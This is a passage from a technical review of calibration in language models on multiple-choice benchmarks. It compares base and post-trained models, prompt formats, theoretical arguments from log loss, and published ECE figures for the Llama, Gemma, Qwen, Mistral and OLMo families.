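The solved examples came from the test sets themselves, and for BIG-bench from the same task as the question. They show the model what the test is like, but they don't reveal the answer as long as the software never picks the question itself as an example. The questions in a BIG-bench task often follow a common template, so five solved ones could help considerably. On MMLU the effect is probably small, because the examples came from all the subjects. A stricter design would take the examples from questions outside the test set, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

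### Results on five benchmarks

On BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks combined, the 52-billion-parameter model's calibration curve was close to the diagonal, and the smaller models' curves were further away. Calibration was usually good without examples in the prompt and improved with five. Kadavath and colleagues plot the ECE values without stating them, so there is no exact figure to compare with other studies.

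Kadavath and colleagues drew the same curves for MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension. The largest model was well calibrated on all of them. The results on LogiQA and TruthfulQA are more surprising. LogiQA was hard for the models of the time, so one might have expected them to be confidently wrong on it. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model that imitates human text should find probable, and larger models had been known to do worse on it. They saw no such decline in their format, where the model reads all the options before it answers.

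The full MMLU test set gives about 56,000 option probabilities, or 5,600 in each bin, so sampling error should move a point on the curve by less than one percentage point. A more serious limitation, as with other all-option curves, is that only the two or three rightmost points describe the model's answers.

Pooling also hides differences between tasks. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues show separate curves for some BIG-bench tasks that had many questions and fairly bad calibration. The pooled curve includes these tasks, but tasks with better calibration or the opposite error offset them. The results therefore support the claim that the model was calibrated over a broad mixture of questions, but its probabilities on a new task would still need to be checked.

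The results also don't carry over directly to post-trained models. In a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. These versions looked very poorly calibrated. Dividing the logits by the same number, 2.5, largely corrected this on three different benchmarks, which suggests that the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme and had left much of the information in them intact.

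### The effect of the answer format

Kadavath and colleagues also ran BIG-bench with its default prompt to see how much the format mattered. Calibration was worse than with lettered answer options. They had expected this, because a letter is a single token, while a written-out answer is usually several.

This is one of the more useful comparisons from the period because it changes the prompt but keeps the same models and questions. It suggests that Jiang and colleagues would have found smaller errors if they had scored answer letters. The prompt format can't explain all of the difference, though, because T5 was close to guessing on MMLU, and asking a model for letters won't make its answers informative if it hasn't learned to use them.

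### Accuracy and calibration across tasks

One might expect a model to be best calibrated on the tasks it is good at. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by plotting the ECE of each BIG-bench task against its accuracy. Because the tasks have different numbers of options, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

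On a four-option task, an accuracy of 62.5% becomes 0.5. On a two-option task, the same accuracy becomes only 0.25.

They found no noticeable correlation, but noise could easily have hidden a moderate one. BIG-bench includes many small tasks, and with ten bins and 100 questions, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.11.

Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated in almost all cases. Within a single model, though, high accuracy on a task did not indicate that the model's probabilities on that task were reliable.

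### "None of the above"

A model choosing among four specific options only has to judge which one is the most plausible. To test whether a model could also tell when none of the options was right, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". In MMLU, this new option is correct whenever D was correct before, which is about a quarter of the time. They judged that the change makes sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions, though it can make some ambiguous.

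Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration on option D became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" far less often than it should have.

A model that avoids one option is underconfident on that option and overconfident on the others. Suppose a model gives "none of the above" an average probability of 10%, but that option is correct 25% of the time. The other three options then share 90% of the probability but are correct only 75% of the time.

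Kadavath and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the number of solved examples in the prompt from five to 20. Solved examples can show the model that "none of the above" is sometimes right. There is a 24% chance (0.75 to the fifth power) that it isn't the right answer to any of five examples, but only about a 0.3% chance with 20, so the model wasn't just missing a demonstration. The model may struggle with this option because its text never looks like a plausible answer to the question, so the model has to reject every other option to choose it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

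The failure limits what we can conclude from the good calibration curves on ordinary questions. A model's probabilities may be well calibrated for which of four options is best but not be a reliable guide to whether that option is right. Many real questions, unlike exam questions, don't come with options guaranteed to include a right answer.

### True or false

Another way to have a model judge an option by itself is to show it just one and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions like this:

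```
Question: How many numbers does the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contain?
Proposed Answer: 76
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Each question appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a random wrong option, so half of the proposed answers were true. The probability the model assigned to "(A)" was its probability that the proposed answer was true.

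On BIG-bench, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated in this format except near the tails of the curve, where it was overconfident. When it rated an answer as almost certainly true or almost certainly false, it was wrong more often than its probabilities implied. The results for MMLU were similar. Calibration was much better than with "none of the above", which suggests that the model could judge whether an individual option was correct when prompted to do so directly.

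The calibration depends on half of the answers being true. If someone showed the model all four options of every question, one at a time, only a quarter would be true. Each true answer would be matched by three false ones instead of one, so the odds that an answer is true would fall to a third of what they were. If the model gave each option the same probability as before, about 25% of the answers to which it gives 50% would be true, and about 57% of those to which it gives 80%. The same model would look badly overconfident.

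The format also worked less well for answers that the models had written themselves. The probabilities were poorly calibrated and often near 50% without examples, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has more trouble recognising its own wrong answers than wrong options written by someone else, because it tends to write answers to which it already assigns a relatively high probability.

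### Why GPT-3 and the 52-billion-parameter model came out so differently

The main measurements differ in almost every respect:

| Model | What the researchers scored | Solved examples | Calibration test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | Full text of each option | None | ECE over all options | 17.5% on MMLU |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | "A", "B", "C", "D" | None, or five fixed ones per subject | Average confidence and accuracy by subject | Gaps of up to 24 points, or 14 with examples |
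| Gopher, 280 billion | " (A)", " (B)", " (C)", " (D)" | Five | Plot with one point per subject | "Calibrated", without a number |
| Anthropic, 52 billion | "(A)", "(B)" and so on | None, or five from the test set | Pooled curve over all options | Close to the diagonal |

The same model could produce both the GPT-3 result and the Anthropic result, because the two tests grouped questions differently. Suppose a model answers every question in two equally large subjects with 60% confidence, and gets 74% right in one and 46% in the other. Hendrycks and colleagues, who measured each subject separately, would have found a 14-point gap in both. On a pooled curve, the answers would average 60% correct and form a single point exactly on the diagonal. Kadavath and colleagues did not publish curves for separate MMLU subjects, so their model may have had gaps like this. GPT-3 might also have looked reasonably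 well calibrated on a pooled curve. But Gopher did well on a plot by subject, which suggests that the grouping isn't the whole explanation.

Adding five examples to the prompt reduced GPT-3's largest calibration gap from 24 to 14 points, so the prompt clearly mattered. The method of reading the answer letters could be another cause. The GPT-3 prompt, as printed in the paper, ends with a space, and the answer letters are bare. In *Mind the Gap*, this combination usually made calibration worse, but that applies here only if the software actually ended the prompt with a space. The paper with the GPT-3 results also doesn't state whether the confidences were raw or renormalised. If they were raw, some of the zero-shot gap would come from the answer format.

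The fixed examples may also have contributed, because an uneven mix of correct answer letters among them would affect every question in the subject. Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples at random, so such effects would vary and partly cancel out.

The plain MMLU wording probably didn't cause the poor calibration. Kong and colleagues used almost the same opening line, and labels without parentheses, when they measured the ECE of about 1% mentioned earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. This is a pooled figure for a much later model, but it shows that good calibration doesn't require Anthropic's format.

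Calibration improved with size within Anthropic's family of models, but GPT-3 has more than three times as many parameters as the largest of them, so size alone can't explain the difference in measured calibration. GPT-3 was trained on different data and far less of it, about 300 billion tokens compared with 850 billion. Better training might well produce better-calibrated probabilities, but neither paper tested GPT-3 and the Anthropic model with the same prompt and scoring.

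Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt and the size of GPT-3, and Kadavath and colleagues varied the format, the number of examples and the size of their own models. But neither paper compares GPT-3 directly with the Anthropic model, so they can't show how much of the difference in calibration came from the model. The prompt and the test together probably account for a good part of it, but the evidence is indirect.

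Such comparisons were difficult across the field at the time. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) found that models had previously been evaluated on an average of only 17.9% of its core tests, and that some prominent models had no tests in common. It evaluated 30 models under standardised conditions, which raised the average to 96.0%, and included calibration among its seven measures. Standardised conditions allow comparisons between models, but measuring how much a model's calibration depends on the prompt still requires varying the prompt.

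## The GPT-4 base-model plot and why pretraining might produce it

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for GPT-4 after pretraining and the other after post-training. Several researchers have since argued that we should expect the first plot, given how language models learn. Their argument is about predicting text, though, and applying it to exam questions requires further assumptions.

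### The two panels

OpenAI recorded the log-probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D on every question in a subset of MMLU. The left panel shows the pretrained model, and the right panel shows the post-trained model on the same questions. In each panel, the horizontal axis groups these probabilities into bins, and the vertical axis shows the share of letters in each bin that were correct. A dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration.

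OpenAI describes the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and adds that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams that OpenAI tried, so a loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the worse calibration. Post-training seems to have changed the probabilities the model assigns to its answers more than the answers themselves.

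The report leaves out most of what a reader would need to reproduce the plot:

- which MMLU questions OpenAI used, and how many
- the prompt, the number of solved examples in it, and whether both models got the same one
- whether the probabilities are raw or renormalised
- error bars, or the number of probabilities in each bin
- the accuracy of either model on the subset
- results by subject or by answer letter

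OpenAI used few-shot prompts in the lettered format for its benchmark scores, and GPT-4 got 86.4% on MMLU with five examples. The plot may well come from the same set-up, but OpenAI does not say so. Raw probabilities from a zero-shot prompt would probably have made the base model look underconfident, as they did for the Llama models. GPT-4 came out near the diagonal, so either OpenAI dealt with this format problem somehow or GPT-4 didn't have it.

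The missing details matter more for the right panel, because if OpenAI used raw probabilities, part of the change after post-training could come from a change in how the model tends to begin an answer. Without the number of questions, nobody can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce in either panel.

### What counting all four letters does at high accuracy

An ECE computed from these bins is an all-option ECE, which is about half the top-answer ECE for an overconfident model on four-option questions. The highest possible all-option ECE is also low for a model as accurate as GPT-4.

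Suppose a model puts 100% on one letter for every question and is right 86.4% of the time. Its top-answer ECE is 0.136. The other three letters get 0% each but are right 4.5% of the time on average, so the all-option ECE is:

¼ × 0.136 + ¾ × 0.045 = 0.068

This model's confidence gives no indication of which answers are doubtful, yet its ECE is below 0.07. The UnifiedQA models of 2020 could have had larger calibration errors because they answered fewer than half of their MMLU questions correctly. If GPT-4's accuracy on the subset was close to its accuracy on the whole benchmark, an all-option ECE of 0.07 in the right panel would be close to the largest that overconfidence could produce. A top-answer ECE of 0.07 would be a mild error.

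High accuracy also means that some points are based on less data than others. A calibrated model that is right 86.4% of the time has an average confidence of 86.4%, which leaves an average of 4.5% for each of the other three letters. Most of the probabilities therefore lie at the far left of the plot, and many of the rest lie at the far right. The points in the middle, where a departure from the diagonal is easiest to see, come from relatively few questions.

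### The same change in an open model

Other researchers have found the same contrast in models that anyone can test. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives figures for both versions of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The benchmarks are BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA (very difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with more options):

| Benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
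|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 54.31% | 63.27% | 0.022 | 0.325 |
| GPQA | 34.65% | 33.64% | 0.046 | 0.597 |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.35% | 39.82% | 0.024 | 0.533 |

If the post-trained model's calibration error on GPQA comes entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 93%, though it answered only a third of the questions correctly. The base model was only slightly more accurate, but its confidence was close to its accuracy.

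Kadavath and colleagues reported this loss of calibration in Anthropic's models in 2022, before OpenAI did, though only from a quick experiment. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with observing it first.

### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Pretraining minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token of the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose that after questions of a certain kind, the text continues with "B" 70% of the time. If the model always gives B a probability of q, and only the choice between B and "not B" matters, its average loss is:

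−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to B | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest when q is 0.70, the true frequency. Overconfidence raises the loss sharply because the loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compare pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of likely text. Suppose there are two options, B is right 70% of the time, and a right answer earns one point. A model that writes B 70% of the time and the other letter 30% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, while a model that always writes B averages 0.70. A model therefore maximises its expected reward by putting all the probability on B. Xie and colleagues explain that repeated updates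 can turn even a slight advantage for one answer into near-certainty.

They make a similar argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preferred and rejected responses. DPO does not tie the resulting probabilities to how often an answer is right. The model learns to favour the preferred response more strongly than people do, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, and this tendency carries over to the choice between A, B, C and D.

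### A model that a simple rescaling would improve

The table shows only that the ideal model would be calibrated. Real models are far from ideal, so the argument needs a weaker premise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which reprints the GPT-4 plot, suggests the premise that training should at least find very simple improvements.

Their example is a rescaling. Take all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a number s, and renormalise. Call the total probability that the model gives to these responses P, and call the share of cases in which the actual response is one of them T. If P is the same for every question, the rescaling changes the average loss by:

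−T log s + log(1 − P + Ps)

At s = 1, which means no rescaling, the slope of this expression is P − T. If P is 0.80 and T is 0.70, the slope is 0.10, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. Some small change in s will lower the loss unless P equals T. So if training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the model is flexible enough to carry out this rescaling, P should be close to T.

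The gap between P and T is a very weak measure of calibration. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at one divided by the number of wrong responses, which is a third for a question with four options. The first section's invented model was underconfident at 50% and overconfident at 90%, but its average confidence equalled its accuracy. If it splits the remaining probability evenly among the other letters, only its top letters are above a third. P and T are then both 0.70, so the gap is zero, although the model's ECE is 0.08. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is weaker than ECE, and a small gap couldn't explain why a whole reliability curve lies on the diagonal.

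They need only the weak version because their main subject is false statements. They show that a calibrated base model has to make some errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In their account, good calibration after pretraining and made-up facts have the same cause, so a well-calibrated model may still produce falsehoods.

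### From one threshold to the whole curve

Nakkiran and colleagues give a stronger version of the argument. They allow a different correction at every level of confidence, such as "whenever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%". They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its log loss on them.

This detects the invented model's miscalibration. Where the model's confidence is 90%, its accuracy is 78%, and subtracting 0.93 from the log-probability of the top letter and renormalising lowers the confidence to match. Where its confidence is 50%, a similar correction raises it to 62%. Both corrections lower the loss, so training had not yet minimised it.

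The rest of their argument is less certain, because they assume that a base model has already made every correction it could easily learn. Other theoretical work supports parts of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for real language models. A correction based on confidence is easy to learn only if the model can work out its confidence before it begins to answer. This should be simple with lettered questions, because the model computes the scores of all four letters at once. It is much harder if the model has to reason through several steps to reach an answer.

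That difference leads to a prediction, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested in more than 650 experiments on open-ended questions. The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they gave the model five solved examples, sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but the base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the 50 samples matched it.

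They also trained small add-ons for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose add-ons predicted best were the best calibrated, as the theory predicts.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration on open-ended questions did not depend on how capable the base model was, whereas Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Small models may have trouble with the letters, which wouldn't matter when they answer in words. This is only a guess, since Nakkiran and colleagues did not test multiple-choice questions.

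Training on log loss doesn't guarantee calibration either. Image classifiers also train on it, and many are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises. The argument therefore applies to loss on text the model has not seen, and it gives no reason to expect calibrated probabilities on questions the model has memorised.

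### Calibrated to text or to the world

The main objection is that training teaches a model to predict the next letter in a text, which may not be the correct answer to an exam question. A model could therefore predict text perfectly and still be miscalibrated on an exam. If 60% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular misconception, the ideal predictor assigns 60% probability to an answer that is always wrong.

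The argument about text applies to exams only under two further conditions. The training data must contain text like the exam, with mostly correct answers, and the model must treat the prompt as that kind of text.

The first condition doesn't have to hold exactly. Suppose that 5% of the answers printed after exam questions are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other three letters. If the evidence available to the model supports an option with probability p, the probability that the text prints its letter is:

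0.95p + (0.05 / 3)(1 − p)

This gives 95% for an option that is certainly right and 25% for an option with a 25% chance. Random errors in the text would therefore make a model slightly underconfident at the top of the curve and leave the rest nearly unchanged. Shared misconceptions harm calibration more because they repeat the same wrong answer.

A related difficulty is that exam questions are a very small part of the training data. Lowering B's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 in the earlier example reduces the loss by about 0.15 per answer. If one token in ten million were an exam answer, the average loss per token would fall by about 0.000000015. It isn't obvious that training would find such a small improvement. The pretraining explanation therefore works only if the model learns something more general that also helps with other text, perhaps how reliable its guesses are.

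The researchers who make the log-loss argument mostly accept these conditions. Nakkiran and colleagues write that their theory strictly applies only to a model trained on the same distribution as the test. They suggest that large models behave "as if" this were so because the models' training data are so varied. They also suggest that the prompt must resemble training text. Xie and colleagues require training data that represent the task. Kalai and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume that the training text has the same mix of prompts as the test.

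If the argument holds for MMLU, it should also hold for individual subjects. Nakkiran and colleagues reason that a model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once if it can identify which set a question comes from, and the subject of an exam question is usually obvious. OpenAI's plot pools the subjects, so it doesn't show whether the model is calibrated on each one.

### Evidence on the objection

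The clearest evidence that the training text matters is that further training with the same loss can worsen or improve calibration, depending on the data. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which also uses log loss, significantly damaged calibration, and that poorly distributed synthetic data did more harm. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on examples of the seven tasks they were testing, its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

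Qwen3 4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the second experiment doesn't test pretraining. But it shows that log loss can produce calibrated answers when the data match the test. The damage that Zhu and colleagues found suggests that log loss won't necessarily do so when they don't match, although overfitting to a small dataset could cause the same damage.

These results also make it hard to know which part of GPT-4's post-training caused the change between the panels. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little further harm to calibration after instruction tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the base and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. OpenAI tested GPT-4 only before and after the whole post-training process.

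TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, so it tests the objection more directly. OpenAI reports that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly more accurate on it than GPT-3.5, and that accuracy improved greatly after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a benchmark where they would expect a base model to behave differently. Llama 3.1 8B was much less well calibrated on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, but Anthropic's largest model was well calibrated on both.

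The lettered format may explain how a base model can do well here. People repeat misconceptions in ordinary conversation, but the text after a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:" often comes from someone with an answer key. Training on such text may lead a model to favour the right option, even if it would repeat the misconception elsewhere. If so, the objection is weakest for prompts that look like real exams.

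The Anthropic model's trouble with "none of the above" fits this explanation. Real examiners don't end every question with that option, so ordinary exams were a poor guide to how often it would be correct. But the model may also be bad at rejecting every specific option.

The evidence supports the log-loss argument as a good explanation of why a base model's curve could be near the diagonal on ordinary exam questions. It doesn't show that a given model will be calibrated on a given exam, because that depends on training data that developers rarely describe in enough detail.

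### Later plots from the laboratories

Researchers still use the 2023 GPT-4 plot as evidence. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, reprinted it to illustrate calibration after pretraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also relied on OpenAI's report for the claim that post-training harms calibration. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the large laboratories have published little similar evidence for their newer base models.

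Outside researchers have tested post-trained versions of OpenAI's later models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o returned a raw confidence of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini on 45.7%. After a correction fitted to the models' raw confidence, GPT-4o had an ECE of 4.8% on MMLU. These results don't show how well calibrated the models were before post-training, so outside tests of the log-loss argument depend on base models with public weights.

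## Which open model families come near the diagonal

Several groups have independently measured the calibration of the same open base models. On MMLU and similar exams, base models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families mostly have calibration errors of a few percentage points, while their post-trained versions often have errors of 10 to 25 points. The families are hard to rank because changing the prompt or benchmark often affects a model's error more than switching families does.

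### Low error without knowledge in the early families

Zhu and colleagues published an early comparison in 2023, mainly of Pythia, a set of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same data in the same order, so size is the main difference between them. The researchers used prompts with five solved examples and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins.

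All the Pythia models scored only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, yet ECE fell steadily as the models grew. The larger models' confidences covered a narrower and lower range, which brought them closer to the models' accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large one both answer 26% of questions correctly, but the small one's average confidence is 55% and the large one's is 32%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 29 points to 6 without any gain in accuracy.

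Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. A simpler possible explanation is that each letter is right about a quarter of the time, so a model that can't make any use of the question minimises its log loss by giving every letter 25%. It could learn this from the general pattern of exam text, without being able to predict which questions it is likely to get wrong.

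A model can have a low ECE and still answer no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues further trained a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B with calibration as the only goal, and its ECE fell to 0.02% while its accuracy fell to 24.75%. When they instead trained the model on the exam questions and answers, without the calibration goal, it reached 89.6% accuracy with an ECE of 8.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also followed the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through its training. Its accuracy on MMLU hardly rose, but its calibration kept improving until the last checkpoint, where ECE went up. They suggest overfitting may be the reason, but they had no later checkpoints to test this.

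The Pythia models were better calibrated on ordinary text. When Zhu and colleagues had them predict a token at a random position in a passage, models of every size had an ECE below 10%, and size made only a small difference. This fits the previous section's distinction between calibration to text and calibration to exam answers.

Zhu and colleagues also found that ECE fell as model size increased in Llama 2 and OPT. The original Llama models did not follow this trend consistently, which they take as a sign that size isn't the only influence. They report these results only as plots. The Llama 2 trend is more informative than the Pythia one because even the smallest Llama 2 model does clearly better than guessing.

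### The published measurements side by side

Two newer papers add figures for base models. Both are mainly about repairing the calibration of post-trained models and use the base model as a reference.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, plot MMLU reliability curves for base and post-trained models with four architectures. The post-trained models are consistently overconfident, and they describe the base models as well calibrated. They report calibration errors for base models only on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. For MedMCQA, they give the models no solved examples, instruct them to give "ONLY the correct option", and renormalise the probabilities over the answer letters.

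*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU with five solved examples. The post-trained model answers each question, then the base model runs on the same text, and its probability for the chosen letter serves as the confidence. The paper doesn't test the base model's own answers.

The table combines these figures with results from earlier sections. Cells are empty where the source gives the result only as a plot or where the detail isn't available.

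| Base model | Benchmark | Solved examples | Probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | MMLU | 5 | | about 25% | | overconfident | Zhu and colleagues |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | MMLU | 0 | renormalised | 24.39% | 4.05% | overconfident | *Mind the Gap* |
| OPT, several sizes | MMLU | 5 | | | | | Zhu and colleagues |
| Llama and Llama 2, 7B to 70B | MMLU | 0 | raw | | | underconfident | He and colleagues |
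| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 0 | renormalised | 38.88% | 1.15% | | *Mind the Gap* |
| Llama 3 8B | MedMCQA | 0 | renormalised | | 9.45% | | Luo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0 | renormalised | 63.93% | 0.50% | | *Mind the Gap* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5 | renormalised | 65.78% | 0.37% | | *Mind the Gap* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | | | | 0.9% | | Kong and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0 | renormalised | | 2.1% | | Kong and colleagues |
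| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, post-trained model's answers | 5 | raw | | 3.75% | | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 0 | renormalised | 57.95% | 1.74% | | *Mind the Gap* |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU-Pro | | | 42.35% | 2.4% | | *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* |
| Gemma 3 12B | BIG-Bench Hard | | | 54.31% | 2.2% | | *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* |
| Gemma 3 12B | MedMCQA | 0 | renormalised | | 4.42% | | Luo and colleagues |
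| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 0 | renormalised | 70.99% | 3.05% | | *Mind the Gap* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, post-trained model's answers | 5 | raw | | 3.93% | | Tan and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MedMCQA | 0 | renormalised | | 6.99% | | Luo and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0 | renormalised | | 3.1% | | Kong and colleagues |
| Ministral 3 8B | MMLU-Redux | 0 | renormalised | | 5.3% | | Kong and colleagues |
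| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | several | 3 | renormalised | | | | Müller and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | MMLU, post-trained model's answers | 5 | raw | | 4.70% | | Tan and colleagues |

The direction of miscalibration listed for Pythia is inferred. Accuracy barely changed between sizes while confidence and ECE both fell, which implies that confidence had been too high.

The figures from Tan and colleagues probably overstate the base models' calibration errors on their own answers. Suppose the base model gives B 45% and C 35%, and the post-trained model answers C. The recorded confidence is 35%. But the post-trained model is usually more accurate, so when the two disagree, its answer is probably right more than 35% of the time. Using raw probabilities also tends to raise the measured error. Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 3.75% by this method, compared with 0.37% in *Mind the Gap* on the same benchmark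 with the same number of solved examples.

The method has one great advantage for comparing a base model with its post-trained version. Both sets of probabilities refer to the same answers, so accuracy is identical and only the confidence differs:

| Family | ECE with the post-trained model's probabilities | ECE with the base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.7% | 3.9% |
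| OLMo 2 7B | 24.7% | 4.7% |

The three base models are within one point of each other, while the post-trained models differ by 15 points. At least in this test, most of the difference in calibration between the families comes from post-training.

### Comparing the families

The evidence for good calibration is strongest for Llama 3.1 8B. *Mind the Gap* reports an ECE on MMLU of 0.50% without solved examples and 0.37% with five, and Kong and colleagues report 0.9%. A perfectly calibrated model would show errors of about this size by chance. Llama's 2.1% ECE on MMLU-Redux is also hard to distinguish from sampling error, because that benchmark has only a few thousand questions.

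Even so, this model isn't calibrated on every benchmark. Its ECE on TruthfulQA was 7.1%. Its close relative Llama 3 8B has the largest base-model error in the table, 9.45% on MedMCQA. The cause may be the medical questions or the prompt, whose wording would suit a post-trained model better. Either way, any claim that Llama base models are calibrated should specify the benchmark.

Gemma 3 has low calibration error in three studies, across two model sizes and several benchmarks. Most or all of the 12-billion-parameter model's 4.6% error on GPQA could be due to chance, because the benchmark has only a few hundred questions.

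The two Qwen models have calibration errors of about 3% on MMLU and MMLU-Redux. This is small, but for Qwen 2.5 7B on the full MMLU test set it is well above the chance level of about 1%. That model's calibration error on MedMCQA is less certain. Luo and colleagues report 6.99%, with a margin of 0.102, for both this base model and a different model after recalibration, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

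Results vary within the Mistral family. Ministral 3 8B has the largest error of the three models that Kong and colleagues tested on MMLU-Redux, but Müller and colleagues found that renormalising brought the curves of Mistral Small 3.1 much closer to the diagonal. The models and prompts differed, so a user can't infer much about calibration from the family name alone.

The order of the families also changes between studies. In *Mind the Gap*, the Llama model has the lowest error, followed by Gemma and then Qwen. On MedMCQA, Gemma has the lowest error and Llama the highest. The two studies test different versions of Llama and Gemma, so their rankings aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still a good reason not to publish a ranking based on one benchmark.

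The table also can't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, because no family in it has printed calibration errors for two sizes on the same benchmark. The plots from Zhu and colleagues cover several sizes, but only for older families.

ECE would also be a poor basis for choosing a model. Llama 2 7B has a lower ECE on MMLU than Qwen 2.5 7B (1.15% against 3.05%), but Qwen gets almost twice as many questions right. Most users would do better with Qwen and a small correction to its probabilities.

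### Indirect evidence from tuning a post-trained model to its base

Luo and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about families for which they print no base-model error. Their method, called DACA, adjusts a post-trained model's confidence without an answer key:

1. Run the base model and the post-trained model on the same questions, and keep the questions on which both choose the same letter.
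2. Divide the post-trained model's logits by a temperature, and choose the temperature that brings its letter probabilities as close as possible to the base model's.
3. Use that temperature on all questions.

The second step measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p / q), summed over the answer letters, where p is the base model's probability for a letter and q is the post-trained model's probability after scaling. For MMLU, each subject has its own fitted temperature.

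For the post-trained Gemma 3 12B, this cut the average ECE over the 57 subjects from 23.68% to 8.60%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses the correct answers, reached 9.75%. The result suggests that the base model's overall confidence was about right on the questions where the two models agreed, because a badly overconfident base model would have made the tuned model overconfident too.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, applied the same method to MedMCQA, pairing each post-trained model with its own base. The table shows the ECE of the post-trained models in percent, with the MMLU columns from the 2025 paper and the last column from *SupportCal*:

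| Post-trained model | MMLU, before tuning | MMLU, tuned to base | MMLU, tuned with answers | MedMCQA, tuned to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
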